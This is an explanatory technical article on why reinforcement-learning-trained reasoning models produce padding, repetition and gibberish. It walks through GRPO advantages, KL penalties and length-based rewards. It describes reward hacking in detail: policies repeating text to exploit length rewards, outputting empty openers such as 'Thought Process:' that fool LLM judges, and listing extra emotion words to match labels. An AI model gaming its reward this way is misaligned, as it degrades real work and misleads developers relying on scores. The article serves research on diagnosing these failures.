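# Meaningless and padding text in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

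## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and what counts as meaningless text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers usually make one by applying reinforcement learning after ordinary language-model training. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The resulting chain of thought often reads like ordinary working, but it sometimes contains text that adds nothing to the answer, such as restatements, stock openings, long runs of one symbol, stray characters from another language, or familiar words in an order that makes no sense.

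*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* gives a clear example of meaningless text. It studies small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and were then trained further on mathematics problems. In one run on grade-school word problems, a model wrote a correct, legible solution, then printed hundreds of tokens of punctuation that had no bearing on it. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, roughly a word or part of one.)

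That run was unusual in that the model was rewarded for drifting away from its starting behaviour, and producing punctuation is an easy way to do that. Useless text also appears when the model is rewarded only for correct answers, and those cases are harder to explain. Any explanation has to involve the training step, because that step makes habits more or less likely.

### One training step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy: a rule that takes a question and the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common method for adjusting those weights. One step of it goes like this:

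1. The policy answers the same question $q$ several times. Each complete response is a rollout, $o_i$, and the $G$ rollouts for one question form a group. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question.
2. A grader gives each rollout a single number, $r_i$. This is an outcome reward: it covers the whole response, usually on the strength of the final answer alone. DeepSeek took the number from a reward model, a trained model whose score serves as the reward. RLVR puts a checker in its place, and the account of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has the checker return 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 if not.
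3. The training software compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The software changes the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The last step follows the policy gradient, which in its basic form is

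$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$. The gradient of its log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely at that position. The advantage sets how far to move, and its sign determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The full version of GRPO also includes a clip, which stops a token from pushing the weights further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, and divides each rollout's sum by its length, which matters for long wrong answers.

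In the formula, $A_i$ has no $t$ index, so GRPO assigns the same value to every token in a completion, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also states.

If four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-1$. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct rollout consists of 200 tokens of sound arithmetic followed by 100 exclamation marks, all 300 tokens get $+1$. If a wrong rollout is flawless until a slip in its last line, the tokens in the flawless lines still get $-1$.

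The advantages change with the difficulty of the question. For a group of eight they come out as follows:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

Training therefore reinforces any meaningless text in the only successful rollout on a hard question more than two and a half times as strongly as it would in the evenly split group. When all eight rollouts succeed, their rewards are equal, so training on that group neither strengthens nor weakens a useless habit they all share.

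Tokens with the same advantage can change by different amounts. The raw score (logit) behind a token's probability $p$ changes in proportion to $1-p$, so a token that was already near-certain hardly changes, while an unlikely token that appears in a winning rollout receives almost the full update.

Training on outcomes does not necessarily fill a model's output with meaningless text. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so text unrelated to correctness gets no support on average from this basic formula. If exclamation marks appear in two correct and two wrong rollouts of the even group, the pushes cancel, but if they appear in three correct and one wrong, the net push is $+2$. The cancellation is rarely exact in any single group, so chance will make the text slightly more or less likely. Useless text spreads steadily only if something breaks the balance, such as a link between the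 text and correct answers, a reward that counts the text itself, or a formula that weights long rollouts differently from short ones.

Reinforcement learning can also credit different parts of a response differently. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, in which a model scores each step of the reasoning. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on, so a useless closing passage could score badly while the working before it scored well. This version outperformed the outcome-only one in DeepSeek's comparison. However, it needs a grader that can judge steps, which is much harder to build than a checker that compares final answers.

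### Temperature, entropy and the KL penalty

Three settings decide how much odd text enters the rollouts and how far the policy can wander after it.

Sampling temperature, $T$, controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's raw scores $z$ by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so that $p \propto e^{z/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens more strongly, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. For example, a token that is 1,000 times less likely than the top token at temperature 1 is only 100 times less likely at 1.5. Temperature affects what the model can learn, because the update can reinforce a token only if it appears in a rollout.

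Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. Some trainers add an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. Published entropies can be slight underestimates. *TreeAdv* (2026), for example, sums over only the 20 most likely tokens because its sampling software returns no others. This omission matters for research on meaningless text because random tokens come from outside the top 20.

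The KL penalty is a leash. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the policy for moving away from it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For each token, GRPO estimates the divergence as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Before multiplication by $\beta$, the penalty is zero for a token whose probability hasn't changed and about 5.9 for one that the policy is now 1,000 times as likely to produce as the reference model is.

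Older work treated this penalty as the main guard against nonsense. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes it as a way to prevent reward hacking that ends in gibberish, and *Back to Basics* (2024) calls it crucial, because a policy that optimises a reward model without it loses coherence. Both papers were concerned with learned reward models, which can give a high score to a strange string by accident. Nonsense is less likely to pass an exact checker, which makes the penalty look less necessary, and some recent RLVR work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out of the objective. Nothing in the objective then pulls the policy back towards the reference model if it develops a stray habit. A trainer can also reverse the sign of the penalty to reward divergence, and that reward produced the hundreds of punctuation marks.

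### Kinds of meaningless text

"Meaningless" covers several things that look different on the page and may well have different causes.

- Padding is readable text that lengthens a response without adding to it. In one run of *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a model with a target of 500 tokens sometimes made up a "second problem" for itself to fill the space.
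- A repetition loop circles back over the same words or the same step, as when a model keeps rejecting and recomputing one result.
- An empty stock phrase has the shape of reasoning and no content: an opening such as "Let me work through this carefully", with no working after it.
- Random tokens interrupt a sentence that otherwise makes sense. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, prints a trace about brackets in a formula in which a lone Chinese character lands between "outer parentheses" and "might not be needed".
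- Familiar words can also take on an opaque use, as in the phrase "disclaim disclaim vantage" from OpenAI's model o3, which Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reproduces.

Random tokens are gibberish in the strict sense because they have no recoverable meaning in their context. Opaque words are only sometimes gibberish. Jose points out that "watchers" looks inscrutable in one o3 transcript, but that o3 uses the word for its human overseers in other transcripts.

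Good reasoning also includes some repetition, so treating padding or repetition as a fault requires a threshold. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of response habits in models that handle images as well as text, counts repetition as a fault when it clearly harms efficiency, readability or the quality of the answer. For example, a response fails if it names a painting and its artist in a heading, then lists both again under "Basic Information". Ending a derivation with one sentence that restates the answer is acceptable, as is a single useful self-correction.

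These are all judgements about what a reader gets from the text. Reading the transcript cannot settle whether the text is of any use to the model.

Gibberish in a transcript can also come from faults in how the finished model is run, rather than from its training. Jose tested DeepSeek-R1 on difficult science questions and published excerpts that break down into fragments of unrelated words. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, no response scored above 5, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. We would expect this pattern if the new host served the model more faithfully, and Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his R1 results.

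The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* distinguishes "gibberish" from the effects of a corrupted cache or a numerical error by whether the chain of thought recovers. It reserves the term for brief episodes that end in recovery, and argues that the damage from such faults persists. This rule of thumb seems sound for single stray tokens. It would have been less useful for R1, whose text, according to nostalgebraist, lapses only intermittently on a badly configured server.

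### Reward hacking and by-products

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for what developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the score they can compute. They define reward hacking as a shift in probability, during training, towards outputs that maximise $\tilde{r}$ while degrading $r^*$. Some useless text fits this definition. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, rewarded longer reasoning, and in some runs the model earned that reward by filling the extra length with newlines and unrelated characters.

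Other useless text has no effect on the reward. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small models that learned through reinforcement learning to multiply correctly but not to stop, so they kept producing tokens after the answer. The reward did not depend on anything after the answer, so these extra tokens were a by-product rather than a reward hack.

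In most cases, you can tell the two apart by deleting the suspect text, keeping the final answer, and scoring the response again. A Chart-RVR rollout loses its length reward if you delete the newlines, while the ZAYA1 trace would reach the same answer and receive the same score without its stray Chinese character. The test applies only to finished responses, so it can't show whether the model would have found the answer without first writing the text.

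Some cases are disputed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better, rewarding it for the right label and the right format. Late in training, the responses grew very long and the reward collapsed. The length then fell to nine tokens, just enough for the format and a label, and the reward recovered to its earlier level. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. That description fits if the format reward was meant to elicit reasoning, since the model earned it with no reasoning. But the recovered reward included the part for correct labels, so a developer who only wanted good predictions may have lost very little.

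A reward that could encourage padding doesn't always produce it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy whose reward included a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the lines contained. On 1,319 test problems, the policy wrote about six lines on average. Correct responses had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (0.63 against 0.51). This pattern would be unlikely if the extra lines were filler. But the policy wrote about twice as many lines as the bonus required, so it could easily earn the bonus without padding, and the result is only weak evidence about rewards that require more text than the problem needs.

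### The competing explanations

Five accounts of useless text are in play, and more than one may be true of the same training run. They can still fail separately:

- The reward pays for the text, through a bonus for length, structure or difference; this account is in trouble if the text spreads just as much in a run without the bonus.
- The grader is at fault, typically an LLM judge (a language model with a prompt to grade responses) that takes an empty phrase for a good answer, in which case the phrase should gain nothing under an exact checker, and would refute the account if it did.
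- The training formula favours the text because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the rollout's length, so evidence against it would be wrong answers that go on lengthening after developers take the division by length out.
- Correct answers carry the text along and it outlives any use it had, which Jose and others call vestigial reasoning; a habit that spreads while being no commoner in correct rollouts than in wrong ones would count against this.
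- Sampling noise throws up an odd token and training keeps it, an account that fails if the same tokens appear just as often when the sampler cannot pick very improbable ones.

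## Rewards that pay for length, structure or difference

The simplest explanation for useless text is that the developer rewarded it. Developers often add terms to the reward for a correct answer, such as a bonus for longer reasoning, a particular layout or certain words. If a policy can get that bonus by writing text that requires no reasoning, training will reinforce the text just as it reinforces correct answers.

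Developers usually reward length because models often do better on hard problems when they write more. But a program can count tokens far more easily than it can tell whether they were useful.

### A reward that makes long wrong answers cheaper

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied how reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) to imitate long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. With a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, responses grew until they filled the context window, the limit on how much text the model can handle at once (about 16,000 tokens here). Responses that overran the window never reached an answer, and accuracy eventually dropped to near zero.

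Their remedy was the cosine reward, which depends on length as well as correctness. A correct response always earns more than a wrong one, and a short correct response earns more than a long one. For wrong responses the order is reversed, so a long one loses less than a short one. Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to think for longer when it was unlikely to get the answer. For a response of $L$ tokens, the reward is

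$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward at the maximum length, with separate values for correct and wrong responses. (The paper's own formula, read literally, swaps these two end values. The version above follows its definitions of them.) In the main runs the reward for a correct response fell from 2 to 1 as length grew, and the reward for a wrong one rose from −10 to 0. Any response that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens got −10. The resulting rewards are:

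| Length in tokens | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| just under 14,336 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Lengthening a wrong response from 7,168 to 10,752 tokens raises its reward by 3.54 points, while lengthening a correct response over the same range lowers its reward by only 0.35. At every length, the reward for a wrong response changes ten times as fast as the reward for a correct one. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly and adds empty text that doesn't change $p$. The added text raises the expected reward whenever $10(1-p) > p$, which means whenever $p$ is below about 91%, provided the response stops short of the limit.

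Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model learned to exploit this by repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions, instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively," less often, which they had counted as a rough measure of how often the model tries another approach. They noticed that the pressure towards length, and the repetition with it, was greater when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

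This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because deleting the repeated passages from a wrong response lowers its score. Deleting them from a correct response would raise its score, so the incentive to pad comes entirely from wrong responses.

In a different setting, the reward for a correct response rose with length from 0 to 10, and wrong responses received no reward. Response length grew explosively despite a repetition penalty, and test performance suffered because the model became worse at stopping within the context window.

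### Penalising the repeated tokens

The repetition penalty applies to repeated n-grams, which are runs of $N$ consecutive tokens. Yeo and colleagues set $N$ to 40. A program moves through the response and records every run of 40 tokens. When a run repeats an earlier one, the program gives each of its 40 tokens a penalty of −0.05. It doesn't penalize the first occurrence, and it penalizes a token only once even if the token belongs to several repeated runs.

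These penalties are large compared with the reward a model can gain by repeating itself. Where the cosine curve is steepest, one extra token raises the reward for a wrong response by about 0.0011 points, while the penalty for a repeated token is around 45 times that. A copied passage of 200 tokens loses 10 points, the entire range of the reward for wrong answers. But the penalty applies only to exact matches, so a loop of short lines that changes one word in each line would escape it.

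Yeo and colleagues compared two runs of the Llama model under the cosine reward, one with the penalty and one without. The run with the penalty gave shorter responses and did better on test problems. Because both runs used the cosine reward, the comparison shows the effect of the penalty but not of the length term. Length had also grown under the plain reward. The claim that the cosine reward caused the repetition therefore depends on the incentive it created and the link with low accuracy, which are decent evidence but not a controlled test.

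The penalty worked best when it fell on the repeated tokens themselves, rather than on the response as a whole. The training method made this possible. Yeo and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, in which a second model estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Advantages can therefore differ within a response. They adapted the usual formula so that each kind of reward had its own discount factor:

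$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

The index $m$ runs over the kinds of reward, $r_{m,t+l}$ is the reward of kind $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens later, and $V(s_t)$ is the second model's estimate. The discount factor $\gamma_m$ sets how far back a reward or penalty reaches. If it is 1, a token at the start of the response receives the full penalty for repetition thousands of tokens later. If it is 0.99, the penalty shrinks to 37% at a distance of 100 tokens and to less than 1% at 500, so it falls mainly on the loop and the text just before it and barely affects sound reasoning much earlier in the response. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily when the feedback identifies where the repetition occurred. Outcome-only GRPO can't give that feedback because it assigns a single advantage to each rollout.

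Their test scores give this idea only moderate support. With the correctness reward undiscounted, accuracy in percent was:

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

A slight discount gave the best score on three of the four tests, but a stronger one did worse than no discount on three of them. A discount that suits the penalty can work badly for the correctness reward. When Yeo and colleagues set the discount factor for both to 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had scored before reinforcement learning. They suspect that steps far from the answer got too little credit.

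That failed run also casts doubt on the count of "alternatively," as a measure of good reasoning. Lowering the discount on correctness made the word more common, because the model abandoned each approach as soon as it didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. The count had fallen when the model was repeating itself, but in this run it rose as the model got worse in a different way.

### Adding length to the score

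A cruder way to get long responses is to add length to the reward directly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried this among several methods of encouraging length:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. The length term can't exceed 1, so a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one, however long the wrong one is. But when two responses are both correct or both wrong, the longer one always scores higher.

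This reward lengthened responses more than any other method in the study, but it reduced accuracy. Gentler methods that left the reward alone and changed which rollouts the model learned from also reduced accuracy. One trained only on questions where the correct rollouts were longer on average than the wrong ones. Another paired the longest correct rollout with the shortest wrong one, and trained on the pair only if the correct one was longer. When Chen and colleagues inspected samples by hand, they found that more responses were reaching the length limit before they finished. They concluded that length results from better reasoning rather than causing it.

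They call the result reward hacking, which fits the length reward because a policy can raise that part of its score while answering fewer questions. But length, accuracy and the share of finished responses don't show whether the long responses were padding or genuine attempts that reached the length limit. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can increase length without improving accuracy, and weaker evidence that the extra text was meaningless.

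Group normalisation can greatly amplify the effect of a small length term. For example, all eight rollouts on a hard question might be wrong, with four using 30% of the window and four using 34%. Their rewards under the formula above are −0.70 and −0.66, with a mean of −0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.02. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the longer rollouts an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Under a plain reward, a group with four correct and four wrong answers would get the same advantages.

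This group would have no effect on training without the length term. When the term is included, questions that the model always gets wrong or always gets right train it only on length. *Chart-RVR*, the chart-reasoning work mentioned earlier, partly prevents this by never dividing by less than 1, so small differences in reward stay small.

### Length bands and exact targets

A developer can also reward length within limits. *Chart-RVR* gave a full point to any response between 150 and 400 tokens and nothing outside that range. The policy was a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, with about 3 billion parameters. Models of that size don't reliably write out their reasoning, so the policy had to write much more than usual to earn the length reward. In some runs it filled the gap with newlines and unrelated characters, as described earlier, and in others it repeated identical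 steps. This usually happened early in training, and the policy could get stuck there permanently because the filler already earned the full length reward.

The developers changed the reward to give half a point from 100 tokens onwards, so that the model could lengthen its reasoning gradually, and to give nothing for length if a response contained more than five newlines in a row. The newline rule blocks only the filler they had already seen. A response that repeats the same step would still pass, so preventing that kind of padding depends on the half-point reward.

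An exact length target causes a different problem. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training with a token budget in each prompt and a penalty for missing it in either direction. Early runs on a 7-billion-parameter model mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model was using about 270 tokens when the budget was 10. Its accuracy was 86.5% with that budget and 88.8% with the 500-token budget.

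So 270 tokens were nearly enough for these problems, and at 500 the model sometimes had tokens left to fill. One prompt asked how many ways there are to take a two-stage test with three options at the first stage and five at the second. The model correctly answered 15, then wrote that it would solve "both problems" and worked out the same answer again as Problem 1. Its Problem 2 was the prompt's instruction about the token budget, for which it wrote that the problem seemed incomplete and requested more details.

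A longer run with a budget of 50 tokens on every problem ended much worse. After about 30,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculation and was adjusting its text to come out at exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, A finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead of B, and the task is to find how far behind B is when A finishes. The correct answer is 56 metres, because B runs at 8 metres per second. The model wrote that the speeds and the time difference "are known", gave the answer as 14 metres, and repeated it twice.

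Reward hacking may be the wrong name for this, because even the training reward sometimes fell in long runs, and a policy that is hacking its reward should increase it. Group normalisation probably explains part of the decline. These runs used GRPO, typically with five rollouts per question. When all five are wrong, their rewards differ only in how close each comes to 50 tokens, and normalisation turns a gap of one or two tokens into a full-sized advantage. Many updates towards an exact length could then outweigh the updates towards correct answers. A revised reward that did not penalise lengths within a window around the target did somewhat better in long runs, as expected if this explanation is right.

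Under tight budgets, the model guessed or wrote terse text that a reader could still follow. The researchers had hoped it would compress its reasoning into a private shorthand, but they found no good examples of that.

A length window doesn't guarantee readable text. In a comment on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the user williawa described training a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast events on prediction markets. The task was too hard for it, and its reasoning kept getting shorter. To stop this, williawa penalised responses outside a set range of lengths. A range of 600 tokens plus or minus 400 gave normal text. With 1,000 plus or minus 200, the model drifted into phrases such as "a logical space open around company strain to move past uncertainty". A range centred on 1,600 tokens produced complete gibberish.

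This is an anecdote, and williawa had deleted the logs. The model's responses had averaged about 1,600 tokens before training, so it could evidently write normal text at that length. The gibberish appeared when the reward required 1,600 tokens on a task where, in williawa's view, the model couldn't reason productively. If the account is right, the absolute length matters less than how far the required length exceeds what is useful to the model for the task.

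### Lists that collect points

A reward can favor quantity without measuring length. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video clip in any words. This makes grading difficult because "glad" and "happy" should count as the same answer. The grader therefore used emotion wheels, which are diagrams that group related emotion words, and ignored synonyms when it calculated the score.

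The model began to answer with long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that an extra synonym doesn't lower the reward, while every extra word is another chance to match a correct label. They had also removed the KL penalty, which usually limits such drift, because it reduced performance.

Under the deletion test, only the speculative guesses in these lists that happened to match a label are reward hacking, because removing them lowers the score. Removing a word that only duplicates another leaves the score unchanged, so these synonyms are a by-product. They appear because the grader doesn't penalize them.

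To discourage the lists, Lian and colleagues multiplied the accuracy score by a penalty whenever the number of words in the answer, $n$, exceeded the number of correct labels, $m$. They proposed three versions:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

For a clip with three correct labels and an answer of twelve words, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ multiply the score by 0.10, 0.25 and 0.44. Lian and colleagues describe the penalties as getting looser from $P_1$ to $P_3$, and in this example they do. But when there is only one correct label, $\log m$ is zero, so $P_3$ reduces the score to zero as soon as the model adds a second word, while $P_1$ and $P_2$ would each halve it. Training with $P_3$ would therefore encourage hedging on clips with several labels but not on clips with one.

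### Rewarding difference from the reference model

The most artificial of these rewards reverses the sign of the KL penalty, which rewards the policy for diverging from its earlier version. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tested negative coefficients between −0.001 and −0.1 to see whether the model would develop useful but unreadable reasoning.

Instead, it often solved the problem in plain English and then added junk. Besides the long tail of punctuation already described, one response correctly found that Bob had 26 marbles and then printed the boxed answer repeatedly. Such junk can raise the reward substantially, since with a coefficient of −0.05, a token that the policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the reference model adds roughly 0.3. Changing the reasoning could raise the reward by the same amount, but unlike adding text after the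 answer, it would risk making the answer wrong.

When the researchers asked the model why it kept repeating the boxed answer, it mostly explained the marble problem again. They took this as a sign that the repeated text wasn't a code. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence either way. The position of the text is better evidence, because tokens after a finished answer can't have helped produce it.

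Low-temperature sampling largely prevented the junk. With a coefficient of −0.05 and a sampling temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible even after two passes through the training problems. At that temperature, a token that would be 1,000 times less likely than the top choice at temperature 1 becomes 10 billion times less likely. Junk tokens then almost never appear in a rollout, so training has none to reinforce. The payment for difference was still on offer, but the model had no cheap way to discover it. (High temperatures can produce strange tokens without any such payment, which is a separate explanation.)

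### Bonuses that did not lead to obvious padding

Some rewards look just as easy to exploit and seem to have done little harm. One comes from Chen and colleagues, who also tried a bonus for words associated with careful reasoning:

$$R = \frac{\min(A, 20)}{20} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

$A$ is the number of times that "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" appear in the response. This was the only one of their methods that lengthened responses without a clear loss of accuracy.

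A policy could get the whole bonus by printing "wait" twenty times, and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal it, so the result doesn't prove that the model was doing more checking. The cap limits the damage, because twenty words are a tiny part of a response that runs to thousands of tokens, and further words don't increase the bonus. Words such as "verify" may also lead the model to do a real check, which a newline can't do.

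The other case is the bonus for at least three lines of reasoning, from the 2026 audit described earlier, in which the extra lines didn't look like filler. The bonus may have caused little trouble because it has no effect on what the model learns when every rollout in a group has at least three lines. It then raises every reward in the group by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

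These cases seem to differ from the failures because ordinary working already earns the full bonus. Every rollout then gets the same bonus, so filler brings no advantage. In the failures, the bonus keeps growing with length or requires more text than the model would otherwise write, so some rollouts always get a larger bonus than others, and filler is often the easiest way to get it. The newlines, the invented second problem, the lists of emotions and the junk after Bob's marbles all fit this pattern.

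The pattern comes from comparing different models on different tasks, so some other difference between them could explain it. A cleaner test would keep the model and problems fixed and gradually raise the three-line threshold until ordinary working no longer met it.

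## Graders that accept empty phrases

Training can reward useless text even without a bonus for length or structure. Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a reward model or an LLM judge, and either can give empty text a high score.

### Summaries that only the reward model liked

The problem is older than reasoning models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a policy learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A KL penalty discouraged text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

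The researchers then trained a series of policies under penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, people's approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation.

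A heavily optimised policy used the same stock phrases for unrelated posts. Its summaries of two complaints, one about a broken fridge and one about a roommate's rent, both contained "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts.

The larger of two reward models was biased towards longer summaries, but this was barely visible in its overall results. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When those edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

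### A training run that ended in "Thought Process:"

An LLM judge in RLVR seems to have an easier task because its prompt includes the correct answer, so it only has to check whether the response matches. Developers use such judges because rule-based programs often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. On VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of graders, one rule-based program was right 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 94% of the time.

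In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. They trained on 30,000 questions, with four rollouts for each.

During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

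This is reward hacking in the strict sense, since the policy earned nearly the full reward without answering anything. The deletion test is little use here because there is no final answer to keep, and the same judge often also accepts a blank space. An exact checker would have given all of these responses zero.

The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but it didn't help, probably because the penalty was much smaller than the reward. If the starting model would have produced this exact response once in a million attempts, the penalty for producing it every time is $0.01 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 0.14, while the reward is about 0.9. The total penalty stays small because a response of a few tokens can diverge from the reference model in only a few places.

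### Why ordinary tests miss the weakness

Zhao and colleagues then tested various judges with ten of these empty responses, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each one as the entire response to every question in five test sets, three of mathematics and two of general reasoning. The standard prompt told the judge to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

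The false-positive rate is the share of these empty responses that a judge accepts. The table sets it beside the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, all in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any phrase and test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
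| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well do better. The more lasting finding is that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, yet the Qwen model accepted empty responses more than four times as often.

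A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor measure of this weakness because those responses are seldom empty. Suppose a model stops after an opener once in every thousand responses. A test of the judge on 500 responses would have about a 61% chance of containing no such case. At the same rate, the 120,000 rollouts in the training run above would include about 120. The rate also rises during training, because each empty response the judge accepts makes the next more likely. This effect is strongest on questions the policy can't yet answer, where a genuine attempt gets no reward and the opener may get the full reward.

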